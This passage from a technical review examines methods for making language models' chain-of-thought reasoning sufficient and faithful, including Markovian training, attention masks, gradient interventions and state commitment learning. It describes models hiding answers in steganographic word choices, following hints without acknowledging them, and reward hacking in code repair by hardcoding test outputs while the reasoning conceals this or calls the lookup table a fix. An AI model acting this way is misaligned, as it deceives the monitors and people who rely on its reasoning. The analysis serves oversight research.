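| Arithmetic (adding 15 numbers) | 1.0% | 98.0% | 97.0% | 81.0% |

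Hiding the question lowers scores by an average of 3.6 points, mostly because of a drop on MMLU. The differences are within the margins of error on ARC-Challenge, SVAMP and arithmetic, but not on GSM8K or MMLU. One possible reason for the drop on MMLU is that the reasoning can reach the right conclusion without naming the matching letter, and a model that can't see the options then can't tell which letter to choose.

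The increases over the starting scores are less impressive than they look. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports that the same Llama model, with no extra training, scores 79.27% on ARC-Challenge when it reads the question and answers directly, and 85.07% when it reasons first.

 

Meta, the model's developer, reported 84.5% on GSM8K with eight worked examples in the prompt. The low starting scores therefore reflect the set-up more than the model's ability. In one arithmetic example, the frozen model used all its tokens explaining how to add numbers, without adding them. Much of the improvement probably came from learning to fit a solution within the token limit, so the twin is the fairer comparison.

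It is also unclear whether the extra gradient helps. Without it, accuracy was about 5 points higher on GSM8K, but 9 points lower on MMLU and 17 points lower on arithmetic. A variant with unnormalized rewards reached 62.8% on MMLU, compared with 55.5% for the main method. In the published algorithm, normalizing a reward means subtracting the frozen model's log-probability, which cancels out of the update. If that is the step the variant leaves out, the two versions compute the same update, and the 7-point difference reflects variation between training runs.

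How well the method works also depends on the model. Qwen3 4B, a smaller model from another family, improved from 13.0% to 71.6% on GSM8K and from 39.8% to 85.0% on ARC-Challenge, but only from 0.0% to 0.5% on the arithmetic task that Llama almost mastered.

An earlier version of the paper used other training algorithms and had no separately trained twin, so its figures are not comparable with these.

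### Damaging the reasoning

If the answer comes from the reasoning, damaging the reasoning should make the correct answer less probable. Viteri and colleagues tested this by deleting characters from the reasoning, replacing characters at random, and cutting off parts of the text. On a task of continuing Wikipedia articles, the log-probability of the true continuation fell by 0.46 to 0.93 more in the question-blind model than in the twin, depending on the kind of damage. This means the probability fell by an additional factor of about 1.6 to 2.5.

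However, the twin could still read the article when its reasoning was damaged, while the question-blind model had only its reasoning. Their results would probably differ somewhat even if the two models had written identical text and relied on it equally. A better test of the training would damage both models' reasoning and give it to the same outside reader, without the question.

On arithmetic, the question-blind model was no more fragile than its twin. Viteri and colleagues attribute this to the task, since they saw it in both Llama and Mistral, another open model. The twin probably couldn't add 15 numbers in a single step even though it could see them, so it needed its written sums as much as the question-blind model did. This fits the earlier finding that some tasks make a model depend on its reasoning however it was trained.

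### Writing the answer into the reasoning

The easiest way to earn the reward is to write the answer in the reasoning and then copy it. The trained models often state the answer at or near the end of their reasoning. In one GSM8K problem, the largest frog weighs 120 pounds, ten times as much as the smallest, and the task is to find the difference. The trained model divides 120 by 10 to get 12, then subtracts 12 from 120 to get 108. In an arithmetic example, it adds the numbers one at a time, writes "The answer is 761", and then starts a comment that breaks off mid-sentence.

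Worked solutions normally end with the result, so its presence there is not a sign of cheating. But a reader that copies the last number will get full marks without using the earlier steps. It will also look fragile, because damaging that number changes its answer. In the earlier version of the paper, cutting the last tenth of Mistral's arithmetic reasoning became harmful early in training. This would happen whether the model was following the calculation or just copying its result.

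Viteri and colleagues rely on the length limit to prevent copying only when the target is longer than the reasoning, as in the Wikipedia task. A short answer always fits within the limit. Llama 3's vocabulary has 128,000 tokens (Llama Team, Meta, 2024, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*), so one token can carry up to 17 bits and 50 tokens up to about 850. Ordinary English carries much less per token, but a choice between four options needs only 2 bits.

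For short answers, they argue instead that the model can't reliably work out the answer while it reads the question, so it has to do so in the written reasoning. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 32 layers, which limits the number of successive steps it can perform before it writes the first token. This argument is plausible for a sum of 15 numbers but much less convincing for ARC-Challenge, where the untrained model gets 79% of the answers right with no written reasoning. On most of those questions, the model could choose B before it starts writing, argue for B and finish with "so the answer is B".

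One check is to delete the stated answer before anyone reads the reasoning, as Yu and colleagues do when they measure sufficiency. In the frog problem, removing 108 still leaves the subtraction that produces it. But the check can't detect when a model has chosen its answer first and then written a complete, well-written argument for it.

A model can also copy the question. One Wikipedia passage about cell death broke off mid-word, after "an". The trained model wrote a condensed version that broke off at the same two letters, so that the true continuation, "d death", would follow naturally. This is a sensible way to predict the next words, but it involves no reasoning about cells. Many word problems are short enough to copy in full, and a model that did so could solve the problem at the answering step even though the question had been deleted.

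### Hiding the answer in a code

Steganography is the practice of hiding a message in text that looks ordinary. A model might begin its last sentence with "Thus" when the answer is B and with "Therefore" when it is D. The same weights write and read the reasoning, and the two gradient terms train both skills together, so such a convention could develop unnoticed. Viteri and colleagues accept that this is possible in principle but argue that the KL penalty and the tendencies of gradient descent make ordinary language easier to learn.

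With a weight of 0.1, the KL penalty alone can't be counted on to prevent a code of a few bits. Suppose the starting model's possible texts fall into four equally likely groups that differ only in wording, and the trained model uses one group for each answer letter. Restricting itself to one group in four gives a KL divergence of ln 4, or 1.39, so the penalty is 0.14. If the code raises the probability of the correct letter from 25% to nearly 100%, the reward before standardization rises by 1.39, ten times the penalty. Standardizing the reward changes the exact ratio.

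The penalty does favor plain statements. The starting model already tends to end a solution by stating the answer, so "the answer is B" incurs little penalty, and a secret code would have no advantage over it. This makes a code less likely but open copying more likely.

The best evidence that the reasoning is not a private code comes from giving it to other models. Viteri and colleagues found that Llama's reasoning on GSM8K also helped Mistral, Phi and GPT-2 predict the correct answers. GPT-2 is a much older and weaker model that never trained with Llama, so it could hardly have learned such a code. On Wikipedia, Mistral's reasoning also helped Llama.

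Other models must therefore be able to read at least part of the useful information. The text could also contain a code, in which case it would help the model that wrote it more than it helps other models. Rewording the reasoning, as Lanham and colleagues did, would be a more direct test, since it should destroy a code based on word choice but keep the meaning.

Transfer doesn't rule out copying. GPT-2 is poor at arithmetic but can repeat a number it has just read, so we would expect it to succeed if the reasoning ended by stating the answer. Success by a weaker reader is stronger evidence against a code, but it also makes it less plausible that the reader followed the steps.

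### Sufficiency without full faithfulness

Viteri and colleagues describe their aim as informativeness and do not claim to have made reasoning fully faithful. They require that "the CoT alone suffices to produce the final answer", where CoT stands for chain of thought, but they do not require the text to reflect the model's entire internal process.

Hiding the question prevents the model from answering directly from it but doesn't affect how the model writes the reasoning. The model could still write a chemical justification for the Stanford professor's answer without mentioning the professor, and it would receive the full reward whenever that answer was correct.

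Viteri and colleagues describe a similar case when they discuss truthfulness. An AI guards a diamond and predicts what a camera will show. Someone tampers with the camera so that the diamond appears to be there when it isn't. A model can be trained to report either whether the diamond is really in the room or whether a person looking at the pictures would think it is. Viteri and colleagues say their approach favours the second kind of report, because it rewards messages that help the recipient predict the next pictures.

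The guarantee that answers come from the reasoning also applies only while the question stays hidden. If a developer trains a model this way and then puts the question back in its context for ordinary use, the model can again answer directly from the question, and nothing in the reward prevents this.

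## Blocking the question inside the network

Markovian training deletes the question before the model answers, so only the words of the reasoning remain. A developer can instead leave the question in place and stop the answer tokens from attending to it. The network then keeps the hidden states it computed while writing the reasoning. It could still attend to the question at that point, so those states may hold parts of the question that the words leave out.

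### What an attention mask leaves in place

In attention, the match between position i's query and position j's key is a score, sᵢⱼ, and the network turns these scores into weights:

weight of position j at position i = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ)

An attention mask sets the score sᵢⱼ to −∞ whenever i is an answer token and j is a question token. Since exp(−∞) is zero, the question then contributes nothing to the answer position. With h for the hidden states at the reasoning tokens, a mask in every layer guarantees that

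p(A | Q, h) = p(A | h)

Completeness, as defined earlier, depends on the words R, not on the hidden states h that the model can still read under a mask. In the XOR example, suppose the model writes only "the first bit is 0". If a program deletes the question, the model has to guess. If a mask blocks the question instead, the hidden state at the word "0" may already hold the second bit, or even the XOR. The model can then answer correctly even though the text leaves a full bit of uncertainty about the answer.

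*MEMENTO* (Kontonis, Zeng et al., 2026) measured how much such states can hold. Its models reason in blocks and summarize each block, and a mask then hides the block from everything that follows. The summary's hidden states remain, although the network computed them while the block was visible. When the researchers kept the summary text but recomputed its states without the block, accuracy on the 2024 AIME fell from 66.1% to 50.8%. Some of that drop may come from unfamiliar input, since the models had trained only with summary states computed while the block was visible.

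A second experiment avoids this problem because the model doesn't have to answer anything. Kontonis and colleagues inserted a random five-digit passcode into a block and trained a small network to read the digits from the stored keys and values of the block's summary, whose text had nothing to do with the passcode. The network recovered 65% of the digits from an 8-billion-parameter model and 71% from a 32-billion-parameter one, compared with 10% by chance. It recovered 27% and 23% from the next summary, which couldn't attend to the block. From a summary written before the passcode appeared, it recovered digits at exactly the chance rate.

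The mask in these experiments hid a piece of reasoning, but reasoning tokens also attend to the question. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) used ordinary arithmetic problems and copied the hidden state of a single reasoning token into a run in which the model answered the same question directly. This often produced the correct answer, even when the written reasoning was wrong. The model could still read the question in the direct run, so the copied state may not have held the whole solution.

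A model can also be trained to store information from text that is later hidden. *Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens* (Mu, Li and Goodman, 2023) placed a new, meaningless token after each instruction and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model with a mask that hid the instruction from everything after that token. On instructions the model hadn't seen in training, its outputs scored 46.6 on a measure of word overlap with reference outputs, compared with 48.1 for a model that could see the instruction and 31.4 for one that never received it. Because the token was the same every time, all the information it carried about the instruction was in its hidden states.

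### Four sets of training examples

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CASE*, combine a mask at answer time with training that prepares the model for it. (They are not the group that removed shared features from hidden states.) They start from ordinary examples, each with a question, reasoning and a correct answer, and derive three more sets from them:

| Set | Question | Reasoning | Answer | Tokens that count towards the loss |
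|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Original | Original | Correct | Reasoning and answer |
| Counterfactual reasoning | Original | Argues for another answer | The other answer | Answer only |
| Biased question | Original plus a misleading hint | Original | Correct | Answer only |
| Empty question | Removed | Original | Correct | Answer only |

The hint is a sentence such as "An MIT professor believes the answer is C", where C is wrong. A larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, wrote the reasoning. GPT-5.5 then checked 500 examples per benchmark from each of the first two sets and found that the reasoning led to the intended answer at least 99% of the time.

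Each loss is the negative log-probability of the tokens that count toward it, and the four losses have equal weight. The three derived sets train the model to get an answer from given reasoning, but not to write such reasoning. If the reasoning tokens in these sets also counted, the counterfactual set would train the model to argue for wrong answers.

Each set discourages the model from ignoring the reasoning. Together, the standard and counterfactual sets pair every question with two different answers, so a model that used only the question could do no better than assign each answer a probability of 50%. The biased set rewards the model for following the reasoning when a hint in the question contradicts it. The empty set resembles Markovian training because the model has to answer from the text of the reasoning alone. Lowering the loss on this set lowers an upper bound on H(A|R).

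Like Markovian training, this does not change how a hint affects the reasoning. In the biased set, the reasoning comes from the question without the hint, so the model learns to ignore the professor's hint only at the last step.

When the trained model answers, the program applies the mask in every layer. Two exceptions affect the results. On multiple-choice questions, the answer tokens can still attend to the options, so the model can match its conclusion to a letter. On true-or-false questions, the mask covers only 80% of the question's tokens, so the model can still identify the claim it is judging.

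### Direct and indirect effects

To measure whether the answer comes from the reasoning, Wang and colleagues borrow two terms from causal mediation analysis, which separates the ways a cause can affect an outcome. Schamberg, Chapman and colleagues (2020) give a standard example in *Direct and Indirect Effects*. Pregnancy makes thrombosis more likely, so a birth control pill lowers the risk by preventing pregnancy, but the pill may also raise the risk directly. Pregnancy is the mediator. Judea Pearl defined the controlled direct effect as the change in the outcome when someone changes the cause and holds the mediator at a fixed value.

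For a language model, the question is the cause, the reasoning is the mediator and the answer is the outcome. *Making Reasoning Matter* (Paul, West and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea using pairs of questions such as "Is Poseidon similar to the god Vulcan?" and "Is Poseidon similar to the god Neptune?" The reasoning for the Vulcan question concludes that the gods differ, and the reasoning for the Neptune question concludes that they are alike. If the model gets the Neptune question with the Vulcan reasoning, its answer shows whether it follows the question or the reasoning.

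Paul and colleagues measured both effects as losses of accuracy. On grade-school mathematics, swapping the reasoning cost ChatGPT 56 points and swapping the question cost it 1 point. For GPT-4 the losses were 21 and 30 points, so the more capable model relied more on the question. CASE counts changed answers instead:

- **Controlled indirect effect:** the share of answers that change when the question stays the same and the reasoning argues for something else. A high value means the answer follows the reasoning.
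- **Controlled direct effect:** the share of answers that change when the reasoning stays the same and the question changes to one with a different correct answer. A low value means the question has little influence of its own.

The two shares are not parts of one total, although their names suggest they are. *Mediation Analysis With Intermediate Confounding* explains that the controlled direct effect has no matching indirect effect. The shares come from separate experiments, and both can be high or low together.

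A changed answer in the second experiment isn't always a fault, either, because a person given the Neptune question with reasoning about Vulcan would be right to notice the mismatch and start again.

### Results on multiple-choice questions

Wang and colleagues tested each part of CASE separately. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. The filler score is the share of answers that change when dots replace the reasoning. The last row shows results for the trained model with the question's text deleted instead of masked.

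| | Accuracy | Filler score | Indirect effect | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92.2% | 0.042 | 0.962 | 0.358 |
| Training only | 94.6% | 0.078 | 0.994 | 0.230 |
| Mask only | 93.4% | 0.610 | 0.968 | 0.018 |
| Training and mask | 94.4% | 0.636 | 0.976 | 0.002 |
| Training and text removal | 93.8% | 0.374 | 0.994 | 0.202 |

The original model changed 96% of its answers when the reasoning supported a different answer, but only 4% when dots replaced the reasoning. It follows the reasoning it is given but rarely needs it, because it can answer these easy questions directly. A low filler score therefore doesn't show that a model ignores its reasoning.

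Nearly all of the increase in the filler score comes from the mask, and much of it follows from the design of the test. When the question is hidden and dots replace the reasoning, the answer tokens can attend only to the options and the dots. A model guessing at random among four options would change its answer 75% of the time. The mask prevents the model from answering directly from the question, so its answers depend more on the reasoning. But the higher score doesn't mean the model has learned to use its reasoning better, and switching off the mask would return the score to 0.078.

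The direct effect is also low partly by construction, because the masked part of the question can't affect the answer when the hidden states at the reasoning tokens are fixed. The measured value of 0.002 is more informative if the program recomputed those states with the new question visible, which the definition suggests but doesn't specify. It would then mean that any information the states held about the new question almost never changed the answer.

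Wang and colleagues conclude that masking works better than deleting the text, because deletion also replaces the hidden states at the reasoning tokens. The accuracy difference is small, 94.4% against 93.8% here and 86.8% against 85.6% on a harder set. Each figure comes from 500 questions, so differences this small could be due to chance. On these benchmarks, the model did almost as well with only the reasoning text and the answer options.

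The direct effect of 0.202 under text removal is hard to explain. If the program deletes the question before the model answers, swapping the question should not change the model's input. Random sampling or new options could change some answers, but both would have affected the masked model too. Perhaps the test left part of the question in place. Until someone explains the figure, it is weak evidence that masking is the more faithful method.

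### Results on true-or-false questions

StrategyQA contains yes-or-no questions that require several facts, like the one about Poseidon and Vulcan. On these questions, CASE raised the direct effect for two models instead of lowering it. For Llama, the effect rose from 0.382 in the original model to 0.480 with CASE. Training alone lowered it to 0.226, while the mask alone raised it to 0.470. For Qwen3-8B, CASE raised the effect from 0.198 to 0.366. The effect fell slightly for a third model.

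Wang and colleagues also varied how much of the question the mask covered, using the trained Llama model:

| Share of the question masked | Accuracy | Filler score | Indirect effect | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 71.8% | 0.326 | 0.992 | 0.226 |
| 50% | 74.4% | 0.852 | 0.918 | 0.294 |
| 80% | 76.6% | 0.930 | 0.834 | 0.480 |
| 100% | 71.4% | 0.950 | 0.746 | 0.650 |

As the mask hid more of the question, changing the question affected the answer more and changing the reasoning affected it less. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model is less able to keep to the right verdict when the claim is hidden. But guessing can't explain the whole effect. With the whole question masked, the model was right 71.4% of the time. If changing the question had not affected the model's probabilities, two independent answers would have differed at most 41% of the time, or just under half the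 time if the model sometimes gave neither verdict. The measured rate was 65%.

Information about the new question must therefore have reached the answer. The reasoning text was the same and the mask blocked direct attention to the question, so the information most likely travelled through the hidden states at the reasoning tokens. Multiple-choice reasoning usually names an option, which determines the answer. But reasoning about a yes-or-no question may list facts about two gods without concluding yes or no, so the model still needs information about the question to answer it.

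The filler scores in the table also need careful interpretation. Random guesses between true and false would change half the answers, so a score of 0.95 probably means the model often gave neither. That would be a failure on unfamiliar input rather than evidence that the model relies on the reasoning.

These problems affect the main result. Wang and colleagues combine the filler score, a truncation score and the two effects into one score with a geometric mean. CASE had the highest combined score in all 12 combinations of model and benchmark, on average 37% above the best competing method. But the mask raises the filler and truncation scores largely by construction. On StrategyQA, the combined score for Llama rose from 0.543 to 0.723 even though the direct effect got worse.

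### Four changes to the training update

CASE needs its mask whenever the model answers. Jia and colleagues tried to change what the model learns, so that it can run normally after training. They train with GRPO. The model writes its attempts with the question fully visible, and a program scores them as usual. To calculate how to update the weights, the program then runs the network over the finished texts again, with a forward pass followed by a backward pass that traces how each weight affected the token probabilities. All four methods intervene only during this update.

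An **update mask** stops answer tokens from attending to the question during the update's forward pass. The backward pass goes through the same masked network, so the update can improve the answer only through the reasoning. One drawback is that the model wrote its answers with access to the question, but the update adjusts probabilities computed without it. The gist-token experiment also suggests that a model trained under a mask can improve by storing the question in its hidden states, where readers of the reasoning can't see it.

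A **gradient mask** leaves the forward pass unchanged, which avoids the mismatch. In the backward pass, it treats the attention scores between answer and question tokens as constants. Training can therefore no longer directly strengthen attention from the answer to the question, but the answer tokens can still attend to the question.

**Reasoning-only gradients.** The forward pass again gives exactly the same numbers. For a layer that multiplies its inputs X by weights W and adds a bias b, Jia and colleagues write the output as

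Y = (X ⊙ m)W + (X ⊙ (1 − m)) sg(W) + b

Here m is 1 at reasoning positions and 0 elsewhere, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and sg (stop-gradient) leaves a value unchanged but makes the backward pass treat it as a constant. Only the computations at reasoning positions can then change W. The error in the answer still reaches those positions through attention, so the model learns to write reasoning and form hidden states there that support the right answer. It isn't directly trained to search the question from the answer positions, but its behaviour at those positions still changes because all positions share the same weights.

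**Adversarial perturbation (FACT).** The program finds the small change to the question's hidden states that would most increase the loss. If ε is the size of the change and L the loss, it shifts every number in those states by

δ = ε × sign(∇L)

It then runs the forward pass with the altered states and updates the weights as usual. The details that answer tokens take directly from the question become less reliable, which should lead the model to rely more on the reasoning, whose words stay the same. The reasoning tokens also attend to the altered question during this pass, so the method separates the direct route from the route through the reasoning less cleanly than a mask does.

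The methods differ a good deal in the computing resources they need. In the table, s is the number of tokens in the text, p the number in the question, d the length of a hidden state, L the number of layers and n the number of attention heads, which are parallel attention computations within a layer. FACT makes its change at layer ℓ.

| Method | Extra computation grows with | Extra memory grows with | Works with fast attention? |
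|---|---|---|---|
| Update mask | s² × n × L | s² × n × L | No |
| Gradient mask | s² × n × L | s² × n × L | No |
| Reasoning-only gradients | s × d² × L | s × d × L | Yes |
| FACT | (L − ℓ) × s × d² | p × d | Yes |

The two masks need the full table of attention scores between all pairs of tokens, which fast attention programs avoid storing. For a text of 11,000 tokens, this table has about 121 million entries for each head in each layer. Jia and colleagues could use the masks on a 12-billion-parameter model with texts of up to about 2,800 tokens, but not on a 7-billion-parameter model with texts of up to 11,000, where the table is about 15 times larger. Text length was probably the main obstacle, and it is a serious one for reasoning models.

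### Measuring influence with gradients

Jia and colleagues track the effect of these methods mainly through gradients. For each token t, they compute gₜ, the size of the gradient of the answer's loss with respect to the token's embedding, which is the list of numbers that represents it at the input. A large gₜ means that a tiny change to that token would noticeably change the loss. They then take two shares:

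Grad-DE = (sum of gₜ over the question) / (sum over all tokens)

Grad-Nec = (sum of gₜ over the reasoning) / (sum over all tokens)

If the sums are 3 for the question, 6 for the reasoning and 1 for the answer's own tokens, Grad-DE is 0.3 and Grad-Nec is 0.6. A lower Grad-DE should mean that the model uses the shortcut less, and a higher Grad-Nec should mean that it uses the reasoning more. Jia and colleagues prefer these shares to measures based on KL divergence, which were less stable when the model gave its answer a probability close to 1.

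Grad-DE includes the question's influence through the hidden states at the reasoning tokens as well as through direct attention, because changing the question's embeddings also changes those states. This is an advantage for someone who can read only the words, since both routes bypass the text. But the shares describe only tiny changes around one input, and replacing a whole sentence may have a different effect. Each share is also a sum over tokens, so longer reasoning can raise Grad-Nec even if the model uses each sentence no more than before.

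### Arithmetic with a professor's guess

In the first experiment, a 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model was trained on multiplication and division problems that came with the hint "A Stanford professor guessed" followed by a number. The guess was right 75% of the time, so the model could reach 75% accuracy by copying it.

With ordinary GRPO, accuracy levelled off near 75%, and the model increasingly followed the professor when the guess was wrong, though its reasoning seldom contained the guess. With each of the four methods, the reasoning contained the guess much more often, but accuracy still ended near 75% for most of them. Reasoning-only gradients gave much higher accuracy on problems with a wrong guess, so that method partly prevented copying of the guess as well as revealing it.

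The measure of mentions is loose because it only checks whether the guessed number appears in the reasoning. When the professor is right, any reasoning that states the correct result contains that number. Jia and colleagues also ran a more convincing test. They changed the guess in either the question or the reasoning, by reversing its sign, doubling it or picking a random number, and compared how far each change moved the answer's probabilities. During ordinary training, the copy in the question became increasingly important. With the two masks and with reasoning-only gradients, the copy in the reasoning mattered at least about as much as the copy in the question. FACT helped less consistently.

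### Code repair with tests the model can exploit

The second experiment gave 4- and 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 models a faulty program along with some of the tests it had to pass. The reward depended only on those visible tests. A model could earn it by fixing the program or by writing a lookup table that returned the expected output for each test input.

All the methods led to the second solution. With the 4-billion-parameter model, the pass rate on visible tests approached 100%, while the rate on hidden tests stayed around 32% and lookup tables became common. The reasoning differed between methods. After ordinary training, it almost never contained the lookup table. In one example, it listed imaginary faults, such as a failure to handle an empty list, and the answer then hardcoded all eight test inputs. With the update mask, FACT or reasoning-only gradients, the table often appeared in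 the reasoning before the answer. This happened most consistently with reasoning-only gradients. The 12-billion-parameter model behaved similarly.

The gradient mask failed here. The model trained with it concealed the lookup tables in its reasoning almost as often as after ordinary training. The mask doesn't change the forward pass, so the model could still read the tests while writing its answer and get the reward. Training evidently reinforced the same behaviour through other weight changes, even with one gradient path blocked.

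Even the more open reasoning didn't admit to cheating. In one of the three published examples, it identified real bugs in the program, and in the other two it criticized the program for failing to handle certain inputs. But all three examples then presented the lookup table as "a corrected version". A monitor relying on the explanation might miss cheating that it would catch by reading the code.

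### Hints that appear only after training

The third experiment tested whether the effect carries over to a kind of shortcut that was absent from training. Jia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on DAPO-Math, a large set of mathematics problems, without any hints. They then added wrong hints to 1,000 other problems. Because the masks take a lot of compute, they compared only ordinary GRPO and reasoning-only gradients.

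Without hints, the ordinary model and the one trained with reasoning-only gradients had the same accuracy, so the method didn't make the model worse at mathematics. Both also followed wrong hints about equally often. But when the ordinary model followed a hint, its reasoning acknowledged this less often as training went on. With reasoning-only gradients, explicit acknowledgments stayed stable, and a broader measure of mentions reached about 90%.

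If that broader measure again checks for the hinted number, it partly measures sufficiency. A model that follows a hint gives the hinted number as its answer, so its reasoning counts as mentioning the hint whenever it contains the answer. The decline under ordinary training would then mean that the model increasingly gave answers that appeared nowhere in its reasoning. Jia and colleagues' measurements of H(A|R) are consistent with this, because the outside model they used predicted the answer with more certainty when given reasoning from the model trained with reasoning-only gradients. The outside model receives only the text, so information in the hidden states of the model that wrote the reasoning can't have improved its predictions.

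## Erasing the reasoning and keeping what was written down

Markovian training and attention masks hide the question and keep the reasoning. A developer trying to save memory would rather erase the reasoning and keep the question, because the reasoning is usually much longer. *State commitment learning* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to work this way. The model reasons and writes down what it will need later. Its reasoning is then erased, and it continues from the question and what it wrote down.

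In an ordinary reasoning model, every token stays in the context, so failed attempts remain as visible as results. Ding and colleagues want the model to learn which parts of its text are temporary computation and which are memory.

### The ball-price example

The model works in rounds. In round t, it reads the question Q and the states it has already written, S₁ to Sₜ₋₁, and writes a thought Rₜ. With Rₜ still in its context, it writes a new state Sₜ in ordinary visible text. The program deletes Rₜ when the next thought begins, and only the question and the states remain at the end.

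Ding and colleagues illustrate this with an equation for the price of a ball. The equation matches a well-known puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball.

| Thought (temporary) | Committed state (permanent) |
|---|---|
| Analyse how the quantities are related | "Let the ball price be x" |
| Set up the equation | "x+(x+1)=1.10, so x=0.05" |
| None | "The ball costs 5 cents" |

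The program deletes the first thought when the second begins. The last line needs no new thought, so under the rules it belongs to the same state as the line before it.

The example shows the format clearly but hardly tests it. The first state only names a variable, and the model can set up the equation from the question without it. The program deletes a thought only when another one starts, so the second thought is still in the context when the model writes the final answer. The model would therefore reach 5 cents even if its first state contained nothing useful.

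The state would matter on a harder problem. If the model needed 3,000 tokens in its first thought to establish that a certain number must be even, the state would have to include that fact, or the model would have to work it out again.

### Persistent-state sufficiency

Ding and colleagues call their criterion persistent-state sufficiency. They take one question, one thought and one state that the model has generated, and compare two continuations. The full path continues from all three, and the erasure path continues from the question and the state. The criterion is

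Pr(correct | Q, S) ≥ Pr(correct | Q, R, S)

Both sides of the inequality use the same state and differ only in whether the thought remains. The inequality bounds accuracy in only one direction, so erasing the thought can improve it. It also applies only to correctness, so the two paths may produce quite different text.

This criterion is much weaker than Jia and colleagues' sufficiency, which requires the reasoning to determine the answer without the question. A model that can solve a problem from the question alone meets the criterion whatever it writes. In the earlier XOR example, the state could be "let me think", because both bits would still be in the question. The criterion also only compares accuracy without the thought to accuracy with it, so a model that always fails in both cases meets it too.

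As written, the inequality applies to each question, thought and state separately, but the main measurements average over all of them, which can hide failures. If erasure lowers the chance of success from 90% to 50% on one problem and raises it from 50% to 90% on another, the average doesn't change, even though the state in the first problem was insufficient.

### Learning the format

A model must be able to alternate between thoughts and states before reinforcement learning can improve the states, so Ding and colleagues first build worked examples from DeepMath-103K, a large set of mathematics problems. A main agent divides each problem into steps and gives each step to a subagent, which thinks and then answers. The program adds the thought and the answer to the main agent's text and deletes the previous thought before the next subagent starts. The researchers keep only the examples that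 end in the correct answer.

They then split each example at the points of erasure. A solution with three thoughts gives three training examples:

| The model sees | It learns to write |
|---|---|
| Q | R₁, S₁ |
| Q, S₁ | R₂, S₂ |
| Q, S₁, S₂ | R₃, S₃ |

The model learns to write each thought without access to earlier ones. This teaches it to continue after an erasure, but it imitates only states that happened to appear in successful solutions. Nothing in this stage checks whether a state contains enough information to continue.

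### 260 continuations for each question

The check comes in the next stage, Counterfactual Erasure RL (CERL). In its first and simplest form, the program erases only the first thought:

1. The model writes 4 alternative first thoughts for the question.
2. For each thought, it writes 8 alternative states, which makes 32 in all.
3. For each state, it writes 4 continuations with the thought kept and 4 with the thought deleted.
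4. It also writes 4 continuations from the question and an empty thought, with no state. These are the skip runs, and all 32 states share them.

The total is 4 × 8 × (4 + 4) + 4 = 260 continuations. Of these, 128 follow the full path, 128 follow the erasure path and 4 are skip runs.

The branching separates failures caused by the reasoning from failures caused by what the model wrote down. The 8 states under one thought had the same reasoning to draw on, so apart from luck, differences in their success come from what the model wrote in each state. If all 8 fail while the states under another thought succeed, the first thought was probably the problem.

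Training uses both comparisons through two layers of GRPO, which scores each attempt against its group. One layer compares the 8 states that follow each thought and updates only the state tokens. The other compares the 4 thoughts and updates only the thought tokens. A thought's reward is the average success rate of its 8 states once the thought is erased. Thoughts carry no length penalty because they don't stay in the context.

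Ding and colleagues introduce these parts gradually. At first, the program erases only R₁ and training updates only the states. Later stages erase R₁ and R₂, then further thoughts, and the last stage also trains the thoughts. If the states and thoughts were both trained from the start, the states would have to adapt to thoughts that were still changing.

### The reward for a state

Let c be the share of a state's 4 erasure-path continuations that end in the correct answer. The reward for the state is

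c − α × len(S)/m − β × max(0, L/L_min − 1), if c > 0

−ψ, if c = 0

The first penalty is on the state's length, and m is the average length of the 8 states under the same thought. The second discourages the model from writing an empty or vague state and leaving the reasoning until after the erasure. L is the length of the successful continuations from this state without the thought. L_min is the smallest of three lengths: the length of successful full-path continuations, the length of successful skip runs, and the average length of successful erasure-path continuations from all 8 states. Ding and colleagues set α to about 0.3, and β and ψ to about 0.5.

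Some invented cases show how the terms interact:

| State | c | len(S)/m | L/L_min | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, usually works | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.2 | 0.275 |
| Short, works half the time | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.350 |
| Long, seldom works | 0.25 | 1.50 | 2.0 | −0.700 |
| Never works | 0 | Any | None | −0.500 |

Ding and colleagues describe the reward as requiring sufficiency first and economy second. The formula enforces that order only for states that never work. Once a single continuation succeeds, correctness and length trade off, so the short state in the second row scores higher than a more reliable one. A state that seldom works can even score below one that never does. These cases arise only when lengths differ widely within a group, and Ding and colleagues don't report how often that happens.

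The reward still depends on correct final answers, as in ordinary outcome-only training. The main change is the context in which the model produces them.

### Why the gap between the paths isn't rewarded

A model rewarded for its success rate on the erasure path minus its success rate on the full path could increase its reward by getting worse, even though this reward seems to follow directly from the definition. For example, if the model succeeds 70% of the time without the thought and 80% with it, the difference is −10 points. If both rates fall to 30%, the difference rises to zero.

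Ding and colleagues therefore reward success on the erasure path alone. The full path affects the reward only through L_min, and they otherwise use it to monitor the gap during training.

The fixed penalty for failure closes a similar loophole. Suppose the program gave a reward of zero, instead of −0.5, whenever both paths failed, on the grounds that the problem was too hard. A model with an insufficient state could then raise its reward by 0.5 by making the state misleading, so that the full path failed too. With a fixed penalty, this gains nothing. If all 8 states fail on a hard problem, they get the same reward and so don't affect the update, as in ordinary GRPO.

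### Four measures and an identity

To evaluate a trained model, Ding and colleagues use four main measures:

- **Accuracy gap (ASG):** accuracy on the full path minus accuracy on the erasure path.
- **Hidden-thought dependence:** the share of all cases in which the full path is right and the erasure path is wrong.
- **Erasure success rate (ESR):** among cases in which the full path is right, the share in which the erasure path is right too.
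- **Marginal state gain (MSG):** accuracy on the erasure path minus accuracy in the skip runs.

They also prove that the accuracy gap equals the dependence minus the share of cases that erasure repairs, meaning those in which the full path is wrong and the erasure path is right. Let B be the share of cases in which both paths are right, D the dependence and E the share repaired. The full path is right in two kinds of case, those in which both are right and those in which only it is right. The same goes for the erasure path, so

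full-path accuracy = B + D

erasure-path accuracy = B + E

Subtracting the second line from the first removes B and leaves

ASG = D − E

A small gap can therefore mean that erasure rarely changes the outcome, or that it breaks and repairs equally many answers. Suppose each path is right 80% of the time, independently of the other:

| | Erasure path right | Erasure path wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Full path right** | 64% | 16% |
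| **Full path wrong** | 16% | 4% |

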